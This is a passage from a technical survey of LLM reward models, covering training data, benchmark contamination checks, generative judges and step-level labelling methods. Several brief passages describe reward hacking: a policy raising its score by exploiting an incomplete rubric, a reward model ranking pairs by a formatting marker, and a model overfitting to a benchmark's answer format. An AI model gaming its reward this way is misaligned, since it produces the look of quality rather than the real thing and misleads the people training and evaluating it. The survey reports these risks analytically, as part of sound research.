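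Skywork's results suggest that it also matters whose preferences the data contains. Among the public datasets that Skywork tested separately, the best score on the preference half of PPE, 69.4, came from a set of 100,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, the same site that supplied the test. That dataset averaged only 61.7 over all seven benchmarks. For matching a particular group's taste, a modest amount of data from that group may be more useful than millions of votes from elsewhere.

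Uncurated data kept improving WorldPM but did almost nothing for Skywork. One reason for the difference may be that people wrote and voted on the forum answers, while language models wrote most of the text in Skywork's pool. The projects also used different measures, loss for WorldPM and accuracy for Skywork. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 0.6 to 0.8, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22, but accuracy doesn't change. WorldPM's falling loss could therefore be consistent with Skywork's flat accuracy.

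The Qwen team presents WorldPM mainly as a starting point for further training. The team fine-tuned the models on three human preference datasets with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, and reports gains of more than 5% on many of the tests. The gains were largest with the least preference data, where some exceeded 10%.

### Base models, mixtures and passes over the data

The training runs by Malik and colleagues vary the data and the base model separately. They used the Skywork pairs, Ai2's larger Tulu mixture, which GPT-4o labelled, and the two combined. These are the best RewardBench 2 averages for three of their starting models:

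| Starting model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

The Skywork pairs beat the Tulu pairs with less than a third as much data, which supports careful selection. But combining the two datasets worked best with every starting model, and using only part of either one made the results worse. So adding a second good dataset can help, even though Skywork gained nothing from pooling dozens of uneven ones. The large gain for Qwen should be treated with some caution because more than half of its improvement over the Skywork pairs alone comes from the small Ties domain.

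The choice of starting model matters at least as much. With the combined data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training scored 64.9, almost eight points less than the one built on the Instruct version. The difference for Qwen was five points. Strengths also carry over from the starting model. The best Qwen reward models scored 71.6 on mathematics, compared with 69.9 for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B.

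The number of passes over the data interacts with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights:

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
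| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork pairs | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu pairs | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second pass raised the Tulu model's score by about three points at the two lower learning rates and lowered it by almost three at the highest. The gains in the last two rows are too small to mean much, because elsewhere in the paper two runs with the same listed settings differ by about a point. No model did best with three passes, and Malik and colleagues dropped that option from their later experiments. Each extra pass took 64 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

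## When training data overlap the tests

Better training pairs should raise a reward model's benchmark score by improving its judgement. The score can also rise through contamination, which happens when the training data contain the test questions or close copies of them. Outsiders checked Skywork's reward models for contamination in 2024, when they could search the training data, and again in 2025, when they had only the model weights.

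### RewardBench prompts in the Skywork pairs

Lambert, the author of the RLHF textbook, also helped to build RewardBench. After Skywork's first models topped the leaderboard in 2024, he compared their training prompts with the benchmark's. Writing as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, he listed 673 matches:

| Part of RewardBench | Items | Matches |
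|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 447 | 233 |
| Programming | 984 | 297 |
| Safety | 740 | 65 |
| Chat and Chat Hard | 814 | 78 |

His script counts a RewardBench prompt once for each Skywork source it matches, so the number of distinct prompts may be lower.

Most of the overlapping pairs came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B generated. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation template, and the model fills in a plausible user question. Lambert wrote that he would never have expected such a dataset to be contaminated. He thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of the same prompts and that the model had reproduced them. Meta could have done this without using RewardBench itself, because some of the benchmark's prompts originally came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. Liu and colleagues at Skywork repeat this explanation but call the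 root cause unclear.

Lambert found overlap only in the prompts. Magpie Ultra has its own responses and labels, so the Skywork models had seen some of the test's questions but not necessarily its answers. This is a milder problem than training on the benchmark's own pairs.

### How word matching works

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. Lambert's script lists every run of seven to 13 words in each prompt, ignoring capitals, punctuation and one-letter words. It flags a training prompt that shares even one run with a RewardBench prompt, and it scores each match by the number of shared runs. If two prompts share one unbroken passage of $m$ words, with $m$ at least 13 and no repeated runs, the score is

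$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(m-n+1) = 7m - 63$$

Lambert printed three matches, with scores of 2,128, 350 and 294. These scores correspond to shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words, which are too long to match by coincidence. The longest passage sets up a game like "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

Short matches can occur between unrelated prompts. Two different programming prompts may both contain "write a function that takes a list of integers and returns", which is enough for the script to flag them. For its second-generation models, Skywork required a shared run of 13 words, and Liu and colleagues still found that about 23% of the flagged samples were false positives. Requiring a longer run reduces false positives but misses shorter copies.

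Matching seven-word runs misses paraphrases. "How far does a car go in three hours at 50 mph?" and "A car drives at 50 mph for three hours. What distance does it cover?" share no run of seven words. zhilin123 adds that multiple-choice questions can also go undetected if someone shuffles the answers or relabels them from "A)" to "a.". Relabelling alone wouldn't affect Lambert's script, which ignores punctuation and single letters, but shuffling can prevent a match if the question is short. "Which planet has the most moons?" has six words, so every seven-word run that contains the whole question also includes the first answer choice, and moving that choice breaks the match.

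### What changed in version 0.2

Skywork removed the 4,957 flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra, about 18% of that portion, which reduced the dataset from 81,973 to 77,016 pairs. The team left in 445 flagged prompts from other sources, which it considered scattered and probably harmless. Although the cleanup removed 92% of the flagged training prompts, the remaining 445 still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, only a third fewer than before.

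If contamination had inflated the original scores, retraining on the cleaned data should have lowered them. The RewardBench scores rose slightly instead:

| Benchmark | Llama 8B, v0.1 | Llama 8B, v0.2 | Gemma 27B, v0.1 | Gemma 27B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| RMB | 69.2 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
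| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| PPE preference | 62.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| PPE correctness | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 |

Even the Reasoning group, which had the most matches, improved from 96.2 to 96.7 for the Llama model and from 96.1 to 98.1 for the Gemma model. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs contained preferences that conflict with those in RewardBench. They also trained on a version with every flagged pair removed and got almost the same scores.

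The gains on RewardBench are about as large as its sampling error, though, and scores on other tests moved more. The Llama model, for example, lost seven points on RM-Bench. Retraining can therefore shift scores enough to hide a small contamination effect. There is no sign that the overlap put Skywork at the top of the leaderboard.

Skywork's dataset wasn't unusual either. Its team ran the same script on two older public datasets:

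| Dataset | Flagged training prompts | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Lambert added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the Skywork set. By itself, that flag could make models trained on Preference 700K look less contaminated than they were. The flag also depended on what developers disclosed. In *add more contaminated models to the list*, arielgera proposed flagging more models. A maintainer questioned two of them because their developer had said they weren't contaminated. arielgera replied that the two models' Hugging Face pages listed Skywork's version 0.1 as training data, and Lambert accepted the change.

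### Testing Skywork-Reward-V2 without its data

In July 2025, Skywork had not published the training pairs for its second-generation models, so nobody outside the team could run Lambert's script on them. Zhilin Wang, who blogs as zhilin123, looked for an indirect test. He had a competing interest as the first author of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA paper that had reported its reward model at the top of RewardBench in October 2024. Skywork's new models had overtaken that model by a wide margin.

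Wang's test used the 154 knowledge pairs in JudgeBench. Their prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK", so that a program can extract the answer more easily. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its answer elsewhere, so a model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

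He ran five Skywork models on both versions. Converted from his percentages, the numbers of correctly ranked pairs are:

| Model | Original | Instruction removed | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | 124 (80.5%) | 103 (66.9%) | 21 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 115 (74.7%) | 108 (70.1%) | 7 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 107 (69.5%) | 98 (63.6%) | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | about 90 (58.5%) | about 82 (53.0%) | about 8 |
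| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 92 (59.7%) | 83 (53.9%) | 9 |

The experimental 40M version, trained partly on flipped pairs, lost more than twice as many pairs as any other model and no longer led the standard V2 model. Wang concluded that the model had overfitted to the JudgeBench format and that its developers had "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark. He also called the test "certainly not a perfect design".

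The difference is probably not due to chance, but the sample is small. The 40M version lost 14 more pairs than the standard model. Assuming the two results are independent, that gap is about 2.8 standard errors if every changed judgement went from right to wrong, but only about 1.7 if ten judgements per model also went from wrong to right. Wang reports only totals, so we don't know how many judgements changed in each direction.

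A large drop shows that a model relies on the format, but it doesn't show how the model learned to do so. The repeated letters give the answer, and all five models got fewer pairs right without them. The 40M version may have learned to use such answer strings from ordinary training data. A small drop doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised the questions in another format would also show one. The test covers none of JudgeBench's mathematics, reasoning or coding pairs, and none of the other six benchmarks.

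The standard V2 Llama model lost the fewest pairs of the five, so Wang's result gives no particular reason to distrust its scores, which Skywork and others usually cite.

### Skywork's checks

Liu and colleagues report in an appendix that they removed every training pair that shared a 13-word run with a prompt from any of their benchmarks. The main sentence of JudgeBench's five-letter instruction is longer than 13 words, so the filter, if it worked as described, should have removed any training prompt that contained this sentence word for word. Direct copies of the JudgeBench knowledge prompts are therefore less likely, although paraphrased or reformatted copies could have remained.

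The team later ran a stricter check, looking for shared runs of five to 13 words in the responses as well as the prompts. They used a large Qwen3 model to review the new matches, and none turned out to be real contamination. That version of Qwen3 came out in late July 2025, so the check followed Wang's post. The appendix doesn't mention his test, however, and the check still misses paraphrases. Outsiders can't repeat it without the data. A reader asked on the paper's Hugging Face page whether Liu and colleagues would release the 40 million pairs, and the thread shows no answer.

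Wang was also suspicious because Skywork's scores had improved on all seven benchmarks at once, although the benchmarks correlate weakly with one another. He also thought contamination in Llama itself might explain the Llama model's lead over the Qwen3 model of the same size. He gives that lead as 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, for models trained on "the exact same preference data", but those figures match the Llama model's 40M version, which had extra data. The gaps between the two models that did share data are 10.2 and 6.6 points. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Skywork's curated pairs averaged 82.8, closer to Llama's 85.8 than to Qwen3's 79.3, so Llama is less of an outlier than the comparison with Qwen3 suggests.

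RewardBench 2 is a partial check on contamination because it appeared only a month before V2, while nearly all the items in the other benchmarks had been public since 2024. The standard V2 Llama model beats INF-ORM by 7.6 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 17.4 on RM-Bench and 19.0 on the correctness half of PPE. Contamination could explain why the lead is larger on the older tests, but so could differences in format and difficulty. Most of RewardBench 2's prompts were new, so the 7.6-point lead is still good evidence that the V2 model is better.

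Skywork also compared its models with human judgements on a private set of pairs. The standard V2 Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Leaked benchmark items can't directly inflate that result, but Skywork built both the test set and the reward model.

### Why openness can be a disadvantage

Skywork published its 2024 training data, and within weeks an outsider found overlap with the tests and Skywork's models received a warning flag. Skywork kept its larger 2025 collection private, and the strongest evidence of overlap anyone could produce was an ambiguous result on 154 pairs. A team that wants to avoid a contamination flag therefore has a reason to withhold its data, even if it has done nothing wrong.

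Wang compares this to the used-car market in a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars stop selling. On a leaderboard, readers can't tell an honest score from an inflated one if the training data are private. Developers who publish everything risk being caught with accidental overlap, while those who publish only weights can tune to the test with little risk. Wang fears that the open teams will eventually give up. NVIDIA had released the preference data for his own reward model, so he was also arguing in his own interest.

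Wang himself accepts that companies may have business reasons for withholding data, so withholding it isn't evidence of cheating. But a score that can't be verified deserves less confidence than one that can, and most leaderboards rank both kinds together.

### Possible remedies

The quickest remedy Wang proposes is for leaderboards to label each model as open-source, open-weight or closed. Unlike a contamination flag, this label wouldn't penalise developers for disclosing their data. It would show readers which scores outsiders can check, though it wouldn't detect contamination. It would also have to distinguish developers who release a complete dataset from those who give only a list of sources, as Skywork does for V2.

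A private test set addresses the problem more directly, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Wang cites Scale AI's leaderboards as an example to follow. Private tests suit open-weight reward models especially well because the organiser can run the models on its own computers without sharing the questions, whereas testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. However, outsiders can't inspect a private test for wrong labels or biases, so they have to trust the organiser, which may also develop reward models.

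Of the remedies, new prompts have been the most clearly adopted. Malik and colleagues had already used them for most of RewardBench 2 before Wang's post. New prompts prevent the kind of overlap that Lambert suspected in Magpie Ultra, where a language model reproduces prompts that had circulated for years. But the protection weakens with time because the items are public and later training sets can include them, so a score from June 2025 is better protected than one from October 2026.

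Wang also suggests training the same standard policy with each reward model and comparing the results. This would be expensive but much harder to game. It is unclear whether any reward-model leaderboard had adopted openness labels or a private test set by October 2026. Anyone with a model's weights can run tests like Wang's by rewording questions, shuffling answer choices or removing a benchmark's formatting. Repeating these tests across several benchmarks and unrelated models would give stronger evidence than a single edit to 154 pairs.

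## Reward models that write a judgement before they score

The Skywork models return only a score, whereas a generative reward model writes out its assessment first. Developers hope that working through a problem before judging a response makes the judgement more accurate, especially in mathematics and code. A person can also read the assessment to see why a response lost. The drawback is that this takes more compute, because the model may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens for each judgement.

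### From prompt to verdict

Any chat model can act as a generative reward model if the prompt asks it to judge. RM-R1, a family of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters, follows a more structured procedure (Chen, Li and colleagues, *RM-R1*, 2025). Given a user's question, two responses and a set of instructions, the model first classifies the question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. For a chat question, it writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), justifies it and then compares the responses. It ends with the letter of the better response, inside fixed tags so that a program can extract it.

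In one RM-R1 example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A is a bare list of 11 symptoms, and response B explains seven. RM-R1's rubric gives accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. RM-R1 picks B, and part of its stated reason is that some of A's symptoms, such as vision loss, are not typical of the disease. Readers can check this reason, and it is doubtful, since sickle-cell disease can damage eyesight. The weights are only text, and no program adds them up, so the verdict need not follow the rubric.

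RM-R1 is a pairwise judge: it compares two responses and picks the better one. A pointwise judge gives each response its own score. The difference matters for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which needs a reward for every response in a group. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons, whereas a pointwise judge can score the responses separately or all at once. But pointwise scores are often whole numbers from 1 to 10, so ties are common, and a 7 may reflect different standards on different prompts.

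### Rewarding correct verdicts

If a preference pair already has a label, a program can check a judge's verdict against it, so developers can train the judge by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. Chen and colleagues sample seven judgements of each pair and give a reward of 1 for picking the chosen response and −1 for picking the rejected one. If five of the seven are right, GRPO gives each correct judgement an advantage of about +0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judgement that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

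Before this training, the versions built on ordinary chat models learn to imitate about 8,700 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. About a quarter of Claude's first attempts reached the wrong verdict. For those, the team showed o3 the right answer and asked for a corrected judgement, so o3 wrote some of the examples to fit a known conclusion.

Chen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

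| Method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Prompting only | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 |
| The same, with rubrics | 90.1 |
| The same, with the reasoning and chat types | 90.8 |
| The same, after imitation of Claude and o3 | 91.4 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounted for 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain. Each later addition raised the score by 0.6 or 0.7 points, little more than the benchmark's sampling error.

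Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the written reasoning helps. They trained the same base model on about 9,000 examples, once to imitate full judgements and once to output only the verdict. Across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the model trained on full judgements averaged 79.2 and the verdict-only model 76.6. Nearly all the difference came from RMB and RM-Bench.

Scores also rise with model size. The RM-R1 models built on Qwen2.5 average 73.9, 77.8 and 81.2 on three benchmarks at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest scores below Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter scalar model, which averages 77.5 on the same benchmarks.

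While preparing their data, Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the 2024 Skywork pairs. In the portion from Magpie Ultra, about 30% of version 0.2, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that opens a new conversation turn, and the chosen ones did not. A reward model could learn to rank these pairs by detecting the marker. The team left out the whole portion and added 18,000 pairs on code and mathematics. It published RM-R1's code, data and weights.

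### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, votes and a filter

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM, a pointwise judge described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It writes principles for each question, criticises the responses against them and scores each response from 1 to 10. The main version has 27 billion parameters and is built on Gemma 2.

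An early experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On the Chat Hard items of RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the team kept only principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%, and for the untrained Gemma 2 model it rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Because the team used the test's own answers to select the principles, the experiment shows only that useful principles exist, and the judge still has to learn to write them.

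Training starts with imitation of an earlier DeepSeek model, which judges each example three times. The team discards wrong judgements and any examples judged correctly all three times, which are too easy. When the earlier model still fails, the team sometimes reveals the answer in the prompt, though some of the resulting judgements skip the reasoning.

In the reinforcement learning stage, a judgement receives a reward of 1 if it gives the best response the strictly highest score, and −1 otherwise. The team needed a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.08). With much weaker penalties, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question.

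After training, the judge can judge the same responses many times and add up the scores. Each run produces different principles, so the runs can catch different faults. Suppose three runs give responses A and B these scores, which are invented:

| Run | A | B | Filter's rating of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Sum of all three | 19 | 21 | |
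| Sum of runs 1 and 3 | 15 | 12 | |

B wins the plain vote because of the second run. To reduce the influence of such runs, DeepSeek trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that predicts whether a judgement is correct. By default, the vote then counts only the half of the judgements that this model rates highest. In this example, that excludes the second run, so A wins.

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek report these averages over RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE:

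| Judgements per item | Plain vote | With the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight judgements. Going from eight to 32 quadruples the compute and adds less than a point. The starting score is also low because it comes from random sampling. When the model always picks its most likely next token, a single judgement scores 69.9, only 1.1 points below a plain vote of 32. The filter adds more, but it requires running another 27-billion-parameter model.

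The team argues that sampling repeatedly can work better than using a larger model. With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 on RewardBench, while a 671-billion-parameter version that judged once scored 88.4. But the larger version had no reinforcement learning and trained on only 50,000 judgements, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

The judge is weakest when judging a response depends on the right answer. It scored 59.8% on the correctness half of PPE, but 91.6% when the prompt included the reference answer. Most of its difficulty therefore comes from solving the problems, since it can usually match a response to a known solution.

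The paper included a promise to release the models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues still described them as unavailable, but Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the 16- and 27-billion-parameter versions in *F²DR*, alongside other open reward models. The training data came partly from DeepSeek's internal collections.

### Judging by explicit rubrics

Other developers used similar training for the J1 models, published in 2025, which are generative judges built on Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Taking the majority of 32 judgements helped only a little. It raised scores on the correctness half of PPE from 59.2% to 61.9% for the small model and from 72.9% to 73.7% for the large one, according to figures that Liu and colleagues at Skywork collected.

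RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM write their own criteria, but the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that people or another model can also supply them. A developer can then change what the judge rewards by editing the written criteria, without collecting new preference pairs. LMUnit and RewardAnything judge responses against explicit criteria of this kind. LMUnit came close to the best Skywork model on RewardBench 2.

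Rubrics can also assess how a policy reasons. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model proposes criteria for good reasoning and a judge scores each chain of thought against them. The policy's reward combines this score with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Checking the answer limits what the policy can gain by satisfying bad criteria, but open-ended tasks have no such check. The 2025 survey warns that a policy can exploit an incomplete rubric, raising its rubric score without improving overall quality.

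Even with a complete rubric, several verdicts still have to be combined into one reward. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a solution in *MatrixReward*. For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses, and a judge compares every pair under each criterion separately. A response's win rate under a criterion is the share of the other responses it beats, with ties counting as half a win.

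The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses and less to criteria that duplicate others, then blends these weights with ones set in advance. To compute the reward, it constructs two reference points from the weighted win rates, one with the best observed value on every criterion and one with the worst. If $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are the distances of response $i$ from the best and worst points, its reward is

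$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

Here is an invented example with four responses and two equally weighted criteria:

| Response | Accuracy win rate | Tone win rate | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plain average can't distinguish A, B and C, while the distance formula favours the balanced response.

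Shen and colleagues used MatrixReward to train Qwen3-8B and tested it on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation. The trained model averaged 63.0, compared with 59.8 when they simply averaged the weighted win rates. The best rival pairwise method reached 61.8 and the best standard pointwise method 56.1. However, the same Qwen model supplied the rewards and graded the final tests, so part of the improvement may come from a closer fit to how that model scores. The method uses an existing judge, so it has no reward model weights of its own, but its code is public.

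### Cost and accuracy beside scalar models

With three to five criteria, MatrixReward needs 84 to 140 judge requests for each group of eight responses. The training run covered 2,560 prompts three times, which required about 650,000 to 1.1 million requests. Asking for all the criteria in one request reduced the number to 28 per group and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. A scalar model would need eight passes for the same group and would generate no text.

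Longer judgements are also better. When Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, its average score rose with the limit. To reduce the delay from writing judgements, they suggest letting the policy write its next batch of responses while the judge works on the last one. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, which the DeepSeek team acknowledges prevents large-scale use of generative judges during reinforcement learning.

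For all this extra computation, the published scores show no general advantage over the best scalar models. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared their second-generation models with generative ones. This table uses their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
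| J1-Llama-70B | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 | – | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| RM-R1 32B, built on a reasoning model | 90.9 | – | – | 69.8 | 83.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes and filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | – | – |
| J1-Llama-8B | 85.7 | 60.3 | 59.2 | – | 73.4 | 42.0 |

The scalar model scores highest on every benchmark except RM-Bench, where two much larger judges score slightly higher. The Llama-based model from the same family beats both judges on RM-Bench, with 92.8. Even Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter scalar model averages 82.4 on the three benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, compared with 81.5 for the best RM-R1 model.

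The doubts about contamination in Skywork's training data apply to these scores too. The JudgeBench column may also be unfair to J1. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 42.0 suggests a stricter scoring rule, perhaps one that counts a pair as correct only if the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of writing a judgement, because Skywork trained on far more preference data than the others. DeepSeek made a closer comparison by training a scalar model on the same Gemma base with nearly the same preference data. Without voting, the results were:

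| Model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

The scalar model was better at matching users' choices and recognising correct answers, but the generative model did much better on RMB, where the scalar model often failed on the harmlessness items. The difference in the averages may not be real. In the paper's appendix, the scalar model's scores on the four RewardBench groups average 87.1, and 81.7 is the average for a different, pairwise model. If the appendix is right, the scalar model's overall average is 70.0, level with DeepSeek-GRM.

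Generative judges may have a larger advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Xiong and colleagues built a test of 1,070 pairs from AI search systems, in which the judge must assess the plan and the searches as well as the final answer. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 63.2% and the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 63.0%. Five Skywork-Reward-V2 models, not including the strongest, scored between 50.7% and 56.3%. But Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter scalar model scored 61.0%, which is within sampling error of both judges' scores. The planning records alone average about 20,000 tokens, and Skywork trained its V2 models on texts of up to 16,000, so length may explain part of their low scores. It can't explain all of the gap, because RM-R1 trained on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens.

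### Surface features

A judge that writes out its reasons can still be swayed by appearance. When Chen and colleagues left out the imitation stage, the judge in the sickle-cell example omitted accuracy from its rubric and chose the longer list for being comprehensive and well organised. The order of the responses can also affect a verdict, so DeepSeek shuffles them before each judgement, and MatrixReward can judge each pair in both orders.

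Training reduces judges' bias toward polished responses. In Chen and colleagues' tests on RM-Bench, GPT-4o, used as a judge without further training, fell from 83.4% on the easy comparisons to 58.7% on the hard ones, where the wrong response is more polished. The best RM-R1 model fell about half as far, from 89.5% to 76.7%. Part of this improvement may come from RM-R1's training data, which includes the OffsetBias pairs that discourage reliance on polish. The scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B drops by only 10.5 points, so a model can resist polish without writing a judgement.

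## How reasoning steps get their labels

A process reward model needs a label for every step of a solution, not just one label for two whole responses, as in a preference pair. Developers first paid people to follow the reasoning line by line and label each step. They then turned to language models and, more recently, to programs that check formal plans and proofs.

### PRM800K: labels from people

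OpenAI released PRM800K in 2023, and later projects still measure their own labels against it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, took problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and had a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 write solutions with one step per line. Labelers then gave each step one of three labels:

- Positive: the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress.
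- Neutral: the step meets the same standard but makes no progress.
- Negative: anything else.

Under these rules, labelers can mark a true statement negative if it hides a calculation that is hard to check. Labelers saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

Labelers stopped at the first negative step for about 95% of the data. Most later datasets also ignore any steps after the first error because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake.

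Collecting the labels was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so Lightman and colleagues tried to make each label as useful as possible. Over ten rounds, they showed labelers mainly solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest process reward model, which meant the model had misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the labelers, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Because of the selection, only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

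Labelers first had to match the researchers' judgement on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and they continued to receive hidden test questions as they worked. The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Without the quality-control questions and unfinished tasks, about 800,000 labels remain, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The problems in PRM800K include 4,500 from the MATH test set. Lightman and colleagues kept only the other 500 for evaluation, so results on the whole test set are contaminated for any model trained on PRM800K.

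### Math-Shepherd: labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with a second language model, the completer. To label step 3 of a solution, the completer reads the problem and the first three steps, then finishes the solution $N$ times. A program compares each final answer with the known one. If $c$ of the continuations are right, the step gets one of two Monte Carlo labels:

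$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0\end{cases}$$

If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The soft label is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight samples, and its standard error is about 0.17.

The hard label has a different weakness, because it becomes more lenient as more continuations are sampled. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability $p$, the step passes with probability $1-(1-p)^N$ when $N$ continuations are sampled. For example, a wrong step from which the completer recovers 5% of the time passes in 19% of cases with four continuations, 34% with eight and 96% with 64.

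Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four continuations. With more continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Labels in the released dataset may be less than 86% accurate, because it used a 7-billion-parameter completer and also covers the harder MATH problems. Completers also gave worse labels for questions they had not seen in training.

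The final dataset has about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with eight continuations per step. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on the hard labels, which were simpler to use and gave about the same results as the soft ones.

### OmegaPRM: searching for the first error

A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations at eight per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces that number with OmegaPRM, a Google method that looks only for the first error.

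It uses binary search on solutions with wrong answers. Suppose a solution has eight steps and the first error is in step 7:

1. The completer continues from step 4. Some continuations succeed, so the error must come later.
2. It continues from step 6. Some succeed again.
3. It continues from step 7. All eight fail, so step 7 is the first error.

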